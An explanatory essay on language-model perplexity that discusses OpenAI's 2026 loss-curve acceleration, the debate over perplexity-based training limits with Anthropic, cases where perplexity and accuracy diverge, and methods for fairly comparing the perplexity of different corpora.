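A text with a low average surprisal can still contain tokens that are hard to predict. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives 85% of the tokens in a codebase a probability of 0.98, while the other 15% have a surprisal of 5 nats each. The mean is 0.77 nats, a perplexity of about 2.15. Almost all of the surprisal comes from the difficult tokens, where the programmer had a decision to make. If the mean fell by 0.15 nats, the surprisal of those tokens would have fallen by about 1 nat on average, which nearly triples a token's probability. Small changes in a curve like OpenAI's can therefore correspond to large improvements on the difficult tokens.

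### A faster fall since early 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the curve for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They left out an unreleased OpenAI model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year and then by 14% a year.

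The acceleration is large, but the factor of seven is uncertain because it divides a yearly rate measured over less than ten months by a very small earlier rate. If the earlier rate had been 0.011 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 14. The early line also averages over uneven progress, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone differ by 0.08. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to training after the base model was finished.

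This plateau suggests something less dramatic than a sevenfold change of pace. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and a large reserve of computing power within a few months. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up, and the fall should slow again once the backlog is used up. We can't tell from the published curve, because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

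Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and should split most text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the surprisal per token. If it produced 3% fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o's score of about 0.904 would equal 0.877 in GPT-4's units, and its lead over GPT-4 would grow from about 0.006 to 0.033. An uncorrected change could therefore make the 2024 plateau look flatter than it was, but it couldn't produce the steep fall two years later.

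The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the test set is small. A small sample is less of a problem here than in a comparison of corpora, because every model scores the same files. An unusually hard file raises all the scores, so its effect partly cancels out of the differences between models. But a small sample from one company can't establish whether the same acceleration would appear on other code, or on prose.

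Measures of what the finished models can do apparently don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this discrepancy arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Perplexity scores one prediction at a time, whereas a model taking a test can often write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

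### A proposal for common limits

Pachocki published the curve partly to support a policy under which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, and expects more of them at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. This range includes 0.693, where the perplexity is 2 and each token is, on average, as uncertain as a coin toss.

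*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four difficulties with perplexity scores that Pachocki names. The scores are hard to compare between companies, they are detached from tests that a developer could act on, they don't reflect progress made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

Models from different companies are hard to compare partly because their tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If one company's tokenizer cut the test code into 20% more tokens than another's, a model with the same total surprisal would score 0.67 per token instead of 0.80. That model would already be past the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, while an equally good model from the other company would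 still be well short of it.

Anthropic replied on 4 December, and its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published its loss curve too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan warns against comparing the heights of the two curves, because each company uses its own data and units. The shapes can be compared, but even the slopes need some care, because a tokenizer that produces 20% more tokens makes every fall in the curve look a sixth smaller. This doesn't affect the ratio between two slopes on the same curve, like METR's 7.1, provided the tokenizer stays the same throughout.

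Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could "pretty easily" make a shared dataset for all the leading companies. Producing the text does seem easy, but the companies would still have to report bits per byte and use the same context and formatting, and the text would have to stay out of their training data. A shared text would also favour companies whose training data happened to resemble it.

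The unknown floor is harder to deal with. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted the curve

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ the amount of computation, $b$ a negative number and $c$ the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The constant $c$ is an estimate of the floor for one way of training, and a better method could go below it. Its value affects how much a given improvement means. If the floor were 0.3, a fall from 0.91 to 0.80 would remove 18% of the avoidable loss. With a floor of 0.6, the same fall would remove 35%.

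### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives examples that compare OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
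| o3 | about 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Their base models predict code about as well as GPT-4o's, but the finished models are far more capable. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but a lower index than o1 or o3, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

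The index is Anthropic's own, but Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found a similar pattern with an independent one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It looked at reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equally good base models, scores still rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% interval 35 to 75%). The estimate was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture, which is some reassurance about using a codebase. If the result held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold there, especially once a cap had pushed companies to put more effort into other kinds of training.

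Kaplan expects that shift. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic warns a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share the second worry, because a company that abandoned the limit could then advance very quickly.

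Developers normally want the lowest perplexity they can get, but a limit would also give a company close to it a reason to want a higher one. Kaplan argues that changes to the training set-up or the format of the test could raise perplexity without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one. It may even be unclear whether a company is cheating if it changes its tokenizer or trains its models to predict several tokens at a time. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first standard that others could improve, though they prefer other ways of slowing development.

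Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The dispute is mostly about whether loss is reliable enough to base a rule on.

### When the more accurate model has the higher perplexity

Perplexity and accuracy can also rank models differently when both are computed from the same predictions. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove one version of this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, for the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. The proof covers decoder-only Transformers, the usual design of language models, with a common type of position encoding, and assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token.

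Suppose such a model can confidently copy every prefix of some infinite string. The proof shows that for every sufficiently long prefix, there is another string of the same length that the model copies wrongly, with perplexity almost as low as on the prefix. Changing one bit of the prefix produces such a string. An earlier theorem shows that these models' outputs barely change when a small enough fraction of the input changes, so the model outputs the original prefix and gets the changed bit wrong. The surprisal of that one error is bounded, and perplexity depends on the average surprisal over the whole string, so the error raises it only slightly.

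For example, suppose a model gives each of 999 bits in a 1,000-bit string a probability of 0.99 and the one changed bit a probability of 0.01. The copy is wrong, but the perplexity rises only from 1.010 to 1.015. With one changed bit in 10,000, it would be less than 1.011. Experiments with a small model trained on copying and with Google's Gemma 3 4B showed the same tendency. Gemma's results were noisy because it sometimes predicted an early end to the line or its answer.

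This part of the paper concerns averages over long texts, and says that a certain failure must exist, not how often it occurs. A second argument applies even to single predictions. Take a model that chooses between two options, is right with frequency $a$, and always gives its choice the probability $1-\gamma$. Its log-perplexity is

$$-a\ln(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\ln\gamma.$$

The following invented models show what can happen:

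| Model | Accuracy | Probability given to its choice | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.80 | 0.500 | 1.65 |
| B | 85% | 0.99 | 0.699 | 2.01 |
| C | 90% | 0.60 | 0.551 | 1.74 |

Model A has the lowest perplexity even though it is the least accurate. B is almost certain even when it is wrong, which raises its perplexity sharply, and it would need an accuracy of about 89% to match A's perplexity. C is usually right but gives its answers too little probability. Ranking A first is reasonable as a way to score probabilities, since A's confidence matches its accuracy exactly. The ranking is a problem when someone uses perplexity to pick the model that gives the most correct answers.

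Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They saved a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps and tested each copy on new strings. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, copies with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities. The task is tiny and artificial, but the result is relevant to choosing a test text. Perplexity on code that resembles the training data may rank models sensibly, but that ranking may not hold for problems unlike any they were trained on.

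## Designing a fair comparison of corpora

In a fair comparison, two corpora differ only in what the researcher wants to study. Real corpora differ in many other ways, so the researcher has to select, reweight or adjust the texts. To illustrate these steps, we can imagine a software company with 500 posts from its customer forum and 100 internal reports on the same products.

| | Forum posts | Reports |
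|---|---|---|
| Tokens per document | 300 | 3,000 |
| Mean surprisal (nats per token) | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Bytes per token | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Perplexity | 27 | 15 |

### Choosing the question and the unit

The question comes first because it determines which differences between the corpora count as errors. For someone planning storage space, the advantage that reports get from their length is real and should stay in the figures. For someone comparing how customers and staff write, it distracts from the comparison. A researcher might ask, for example, whether a given amount of forum text is harder to predict than the same amount of report text on the same subjects. Writing the question down before scoring any text prevents the researcher from later picking whichever version gives the largest gap.

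For comparing a given amount of text, the appropriate unit is bits per byte, in which the posts score 1.22 and the reports 0.81. The result still depends partly on the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) demonstrates this with a model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Such a model's bits per byte are the number of tokens per byte times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token has a surprisal of 16.6 bits, so the posts would score 4.26 bits per byte and the reports 3.46. The posts score 23% higher only because the tokenizer cuts them into shorter pieces. A trained model can offset much of this difference by assigning high probability to the later pieces of a word, but it may not offset all of it.

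### Scoring the same positions with the same context

Most tokens in a report have more context than any token in a post, and surprisal falls as context grows. The researcher therefore gives the model each document from its beginning but measures perplexity only on tokens 100 to 300. This also excludes greetings and title pages.

On these tokens, the mean surprisal is 3.05 nats for the posts and 3.0 for the reports, which gives perplexities of 21 and 20. The gap has shrunk from 0.6 nats per token to 0.05. Nearly all of the original difference in perplexity came from the later parts of the reports, where the model had more context.

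In bits per byte, however, the posts score 1.13 and the reports 0.90, a difference of 25%. Both results are correct, because a token covers 23% more text in the reports. If words average 5.2 bytes in the posts and 6.5 in the reports, including the space, both corpora come to about 5.9 bits per word. Customers' choice of words is then no less predictable than the staff's, but their words are shorter, so the same number of bytes contains more of them. A researcher interested in word choice should report bits per word and conclude that there is no gap.

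Tokens at the same position in different documents do not have exactly the same amount of context either. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* reports 2.4 to 5.5 bytes per token across documents, so 4,096 bytes of context were about 1,000 tokens in one book and 1,600 in another. In the invented case, 100 tokens are 390 bytes of a post and 480 bytes of a report. Scoring bytes 390 to 1,170 of every document would match the context more closely. In the reports, this range covers roughly tokens 81 to 244, which have slightly less context than tokens 100 to 300, so the reports' score would probably rise a little.

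This step discards 93% of each report, and the result applies only to the early part of a document. In a real forum, many posts would be too short to include, and customers who write 300 tokens may not write like those who write 50. An earlier range, such as tokens 30 to 80, would include more posts but make each post's score noisier.

### Matching the mixture of subjects

Some of the remaining gap may come from what people write about. Suppose the documents deal with either technical faults or purchases, and that customers write mostly about faults:

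| Subject | Posts: share of text | Posts: bits per byte | Reports: share of text | Reports: bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 70% | 1.20 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Purchases | 30% | 0.96 | 70% | 0.86 |
| All | | 1.13 | | 0.90 |

Giving each subject half the weight in both corpora changes the totals to 1.08 and 0.93 bits per byte. The gap falls from 0.23 to 0.15, so about a third of it came from the difference in subject mix. A larger imbalance could have reversed the order, as it did with the chats and reports in the earlier example.

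The choice of weights matters because the gap is twice as large for faults as for purchases. Weighting both corpora by the forum's mixture would give a gap of 0.17, and using the reports' mixture would give 0.13. The separate rows are therefore worth publishing along with the total. Weighting also requires labelling every document, and it gives rare combinations more influence. If only 30 of the 100 reports are about faults, those 30 still determine half of the reports' score.

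### Using several models and giving an interval

The scoring model may simply have been trained on more text like the reports, so the researcher repeats the calculation with a model trained on more forum text. The researcher also repeats it with a model that predicts single bytes, which has no tokenizer that could favour either corpus.

| Scoring model | Posts | Reports | Gap in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
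| Original | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Trained on more forum text | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Predicts single bytes | 1.12 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

All three models give the same order but different sizes for the gap. Extra training on samples of each corpus, as in the earlier example of contracts and news, would be a further test. *EPIC-EuroParl-UdS* (2026), a study of speech and writing from the European Parliament, reports that such training lowered GPT-2's mean surprisal in every part of its collection. Speech had systematically higher surprisal than writing, which the paper attributes to the likely higher entropy of speech. A better model might still narrow the gap.

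The last step is to compute a 95% interval for the gap, using documents rather than tokens as the units of the sample. If the standard deviation among documents on the same subject is 0.20 bits per byte for the posts and 0.12 for the reports, the interval for the gap of 0.15 runs from about 0.12 to 0.18. If a few customers wrote most of the posts, the interval should be wider.

The researcher can now conclude that forum text takes 10 to 16% more bits per byte than report text under three models, early in a document and with equal shares of the two subjects. That difference is much smaller than one might infer from perplexities of 27 and 15. The comparison does not show why the posts are harder to predict. Spelling, pasted error messages and shorter words could all contribute, and the models may still have learned less about forums than about reports.

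### Adjusting for length and subject by regression

Regression is an alternative that keeps all the text. Instead of discarding tokens, the researcher estimates how length and subject affect a document's mean surprisal $H_d$ and subtracts those effects:

$$H_d=\alpha+\beta\,\text{forum}_d+f(\text{length}_d)+\gamma_{\text{subject}(d)}+\varepsilon_d.$$

Here $\text{forum}_d$ is 1 for a post and 0 for a report, $f$ is a curve for the effect of length, $\gamma$ is the effect of the subject and $\varepsilon_d$ is what remains unexplained. The coefficient $\beta$ is the gap between posts and reports of the same length on the same subject.

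This works only if some posts and reports have similar lengths. Otherwise the result depends on how the regression extrapolates to lengths that one corpus lacks. Suppose post lengths vary a little around 300 tokens and report lengths vary a little around 3,000. Among the reports, each extra 1,000 tokens lowers the mean by 0.03 nats, while among the posts each extra 100 tokens lowers it by 0.1. A straight line with the reports' slope attributes 0.08 nats of the 0.6-nat gap to length. A line with the posts' slope attributes 2.7 nats to length, more than four times the gap. Software will estimate $\beta$ whether or not the lengths overlap, often with a narrow interval.

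A safer version predicts each token's surprisal from its position, using only positions that occur in both corpora. Hao and colleagues also used position as a predictor when they modeled reading times, and fitted its effect with a flexible curve rather than a straight line. They included each word's length and frequency as well, to measure only what surprisal explained beyond these simpler measures.

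Adjusting for more variables does not always make a comparison fairer. Suppose that adjusting for the share of misspelt words reduces the gap from 0.15 to 0.05 bits per byte. The 0.05 figure is the better answer to whether customers' sentences would be harder to predict even in standard spelling. But for a researcher studying how predictable forum writing is, the adjustment removes most of what they wanted to measure, because unusual spelling is part of forum writing. The same applies to sentence length and word frequency in a study of style. Adjusting for genre would leave nothing to estimate, since every post belongs to one genre and every report to the other.

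Length can be part of the difference between two corpora. A customer who skips the background writes a text that is shorter and harder to predict. Matching the texts by length then removes one effect of skipping the background, though the researcher may want that.

### Comparing two versions of the same content

A paired design avoids much of this adjustment by holding the content constant. In the invented case, staff could rewrite 100 forum posts in the style of a report, and the researcher would score both versions of each post and average the differences.

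*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why this helps. The paper treats a sentence's probability as depending on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether the sentence does so grammatically. GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because people rarely write about several moons. Comparing sentences with the same message largely cancels the message's effect on probability.

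They tested the theory on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. In English, the models gave the correct sentence a higher probability than its incorrect partner about 80% of the time. When they pooled the sentences, a randomly chosen correct one outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one at most 75% of the time with any of five scoring formulas.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If both versions have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their scores correlate with coefficient $\rho$, the variance of the difference within a pair is

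$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

If the scores of paired posts and reports have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their difference is a fifth of what it would be for unrelated documents, so 100 pairs estimate the mean difference as precisely as 500 posts and 500 unrelated reports.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) used pairs to study how AI editing changes personal stories. GPT-2 scored the originals and three AI rewrites of each:

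| Version | Perplexity | Change in mean surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8 | |
| Rewritten by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8 | −0.04 |
| Rewritten by Claude Sonnet | 20.7 | −0.10 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.4 | 17.7 | −0.25 |

The subject can't explain these differences, because every version has the same story. But rewriting a text can also change its length and bytes per token, so a paired study still needs to use the same unit and amount of context for every version.

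The choice of unit made a large difference in *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal*, which compares advanced and elementary versions of Guardian articles using only the frequency of each word. Simplification lowered mean surprisal per word from 7.55 to 7.34 nats, or about 3%. Total surprisal per sentence fell by 43.9 nats, but 90% of that drop came from sentences being 5.3 words shorter. A comparison per sentence would therefore mostly measure sentence length.

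A paired design doesn't correct for the scoring model's training data. Mielke and colleagues showed this when they tested the common belief that translated text is easier to predict than text by native writers. They used the European Parliament's proceedings, which record the language in which each speaker originally spoke. Because no sentence is both original and translated in the same language, they estimated the content from its versions in other languages. Their formula for the surprisal of sentence $i$ in language $j$ is

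$$y_{ij}=n_i\,e^{d_j}\,e^{\varepsilon_{ij}},$$

where $n_i$ is the amount of information in the sentence, $d_j$ the difficulty of the language and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ random variation. They gave the original and translated parts of each language separate values of $d$.

Original text seemed harder to predict than translations when the models were trained mostly on translations, with $d$ higher by 0.027 ± 0.023, or nearly 3% more surprisal. After the researchers trained new models on equal amounts of both, the difference was −0.0044 ± 0.022, which is indistinguishable from zero.

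In the invented case, pairing mainly takes staff time. The rewriters may also add explanations that the customer left out, and then the two versions no longer have the same content. The result applies only to rewritten posts, which may be easier or harder to predict than the reports staff normally write.

### Subtracting a reference score

When matched versions are impossible to produce, a reference score can remove one known influence from each text. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) describes a score that subtracts the effect of word frequency. Suppose two sentences are identical except that one mentions France and the other Tuvalu. If "France" is 1,000 times as common as "Tuvalu", that difference alone can add 6.9 nats to the surprisal of the Tuvalu sentence. If the sentence has eight tokens, its mean surprisal per token would be 0.86 nats higher, although it is just as fluent.

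The adjusted score, called SLOR, compares each token's probability in context with its general frequency $p(x_i)$:

$$\text{SLOR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})-\ln p(x_i)\right].$$

Hu and colleagues show that SLOR equals the average pointwise mutual information between each token and its context, which measures how much the context raises the token's probability. If the context makes "France" and "Tuvalu" more likely by the same factor, the sentences containing them get the same SLOR.

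Suppose that a model using only token frequencies gives tokens 100 to 300 a mean surprisal of 6.9 nats in the posts and 7.4 in the reports. The full model gave 3.05 and 3.0, so context reduces surprisal by 3.85 nats per token in the posts and 4.4 in the reports. The reports use rarer tokens, but context helps more in predicting them. These two differences nearly cancel, so comparing the perplexities alone would miss both. As a share of the frequency model's surprisal, the reductions are 56% and 59%. These percentages would be the same per byte, because changing the unit multiplies both models' scores by the same factor.

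Subtracting frequency also removes differences in vocabulary, so SLOR is a poor way to test whether one corpus uses more unusual words. The scores also depend on where the frequencies come from. If they come from news articles, ordinary forum slang will count as rare. The Binoculars detector uses expected surprisal as its reference instead of word frequency.

Such adjustments improve a comparison but do not replace matched texts. In tests by Hu and colleagues, SLOR and mean log-probability separated correct from incorrect sentences better than the other formulas, but both were less accurate than directly comparing paired sentences.

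### Surprising science and abstract length

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (September 2025) shows how much controls can change a result. Zhen Zhang and James Evans asked whether abstracts with high perplexity belong to papers that surprise other scientists. They scored most of the abstracts with the models OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B.

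One part of the study used 8,005 conference papers from OpenReview, a website that publishes reviewers' scores. Papers with higher perplexity received slightly higher ratings, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.07 depending on the model. The largest correlation explains only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings. Reviewers were slightly less confident about papers with higher perplexity, but the correlation was only −0.05 under DeepSeek and near zero under Llama. Under the two OLMo models, reviewers disagreed significantly more about the fifth of papers with the highest perplexity than about the fifth with the lowest, but the difference was not significant under the other two models.

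Length strongly affects the perplexity of texts as short as abstracts, so Zhang and Evans divided the conference papers into four groups by abstract length. Within every group, higher perplexity still went with higher ratings, lower confidence and more disagreement. These patterns are weak, but length is unlikely to explain them.

The controls mattered more in an analysis of about 1.8 million journal papers from the natural and social sciences. High-perplexity papers were more common in the 5% of journals with the highest impact factors (a citation-based measure) and in the 5% with the lowest. The table gives odds ratios before and after adjustment for abstract length, field and publication date. A ratio of 2 means the odds double when perplexity is 2.7 times as high.

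| Scoring model | Top journals, before | Top journals, after | Bottom journals, before | Bottom journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1.96 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.89 | 1.92 | 2.05 | 1.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.72 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 1.76 | 1.85 | 1.65 | 1.12 |

After the adjustment, the link with top journals remained, but most of the link with bottom journals disappeared. The paper describes the pattern as robust, which is more true of its direction than its size. The pattern also varied between fields. For bottom journals, separate calculations gave an odds ratio of 3.77 in the social sciences and 0.84 in chemistry. In the arts and humanities, high-perplexity papers were less common in top journals, with odds ratios of 0.32 or lower.

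As a basic check, the researchers tested whether review articles had lower perplexity than original research, which they expected because reviews summarise existing knowledge. This held for three models, but under DeepSeek the averages were 13.32 for reviews and 11.49 for research. A few extreme abstracts may be responsible. The two groups make up over 98% of the papers that DeepSeek scored, yet a table covering 45 fewer papers gives an overall mean of 10.42, which is lower than both group averages. DeepSeek ranked papers much as the other models did, with correlations of at least 0.96, so median perplexities might well show no reversal.

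The link between perplexity and surprise still has several other possible explanations. The researchers found words such as "follow", "old" and "usual" more often in low-perplexity abstracts and took them as signs of incremental work. But clinical abstracts often contain "follow-up", "years old" and "usual care", so the words may also reflect a standard format. Because the scores are per token, the way the tokenizer splits a field's technical terms can raise or lower the whole field's perplexity. The checks by abstract length for the conference papers don't account for topic or the authors' first language, even though Liang and colleagues had found lower perplexity in abstracts from non-English-speaking countries.

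When an analysis of a separate set of 10,766 conference papers controlled for venue as well as abstract length, the odds ratio for winning an award, based on perplexity under OLMo-1B, rose from 2.63 to 3.08. Differences between conferences are therefore an unlikely explanation, but only 127 of the papers had won awards, and the 95% interval was wide, from 1.39 to 6.83.

### Ambiguous sentences with and without context

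*Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, July 2025) used perplexity to study whether language models detect that a sentence has two meanings. The collection has 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences. In one, a man in a park admires the *dujuan* on a branch, where *dujuan* can mean either a cuckoo or an azalea.

Qwen3 models of several sizes scored each sentence on its own, with context that left it ambiguous, and with context that made its meaning clear. Perplexity was generally lower with context than without it, but did not differ significantly between the two kinds of context.

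Wu and colleagues left out examples in which the two versions with context differed substantially in length, so length was roughly constant only between those two. The sentence on its own was shorter than either, so its higher perplexity is weak evidence about ambiguity. On the invented curve from the discussion of length, perplexity falls from 38 for a 20-token text to 25 for a 60-token text, whatever the extra 40 tokens mean.

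Perplexity also depends on which tokens the average includes. The paper defines it as an average over the whole sequence and mentions context both before and after the sentence. Qwen3 predicts from left to right, so later words can't make the sentence easier to predict. They can lower the perplexity only if the average includes them. In that case, the versions differ in which tokens the model scored as well as in how much context it had.

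The comparison between the two kinds of context is much fairer, and the researchers cautiously conclude that perplexity may not be a reliable sign of whether a model understands ambiguity. But there is no strong reason to expect a difference in perplexity between the two. A passage about flowers makes *dujuan* more likely to appear in the sense of "azalea" and less likely to appear in the sense of "cuckoo", so the word's overall probability could rise, fall or stay the same. A stronger test would score only the tokens of the ambiguous sentence, after equally long passages that settle its meaning, leave it open or are unrelated to it. An interval for the average difference would then show whether the effect is close to zero or the sample was too small to detect it.
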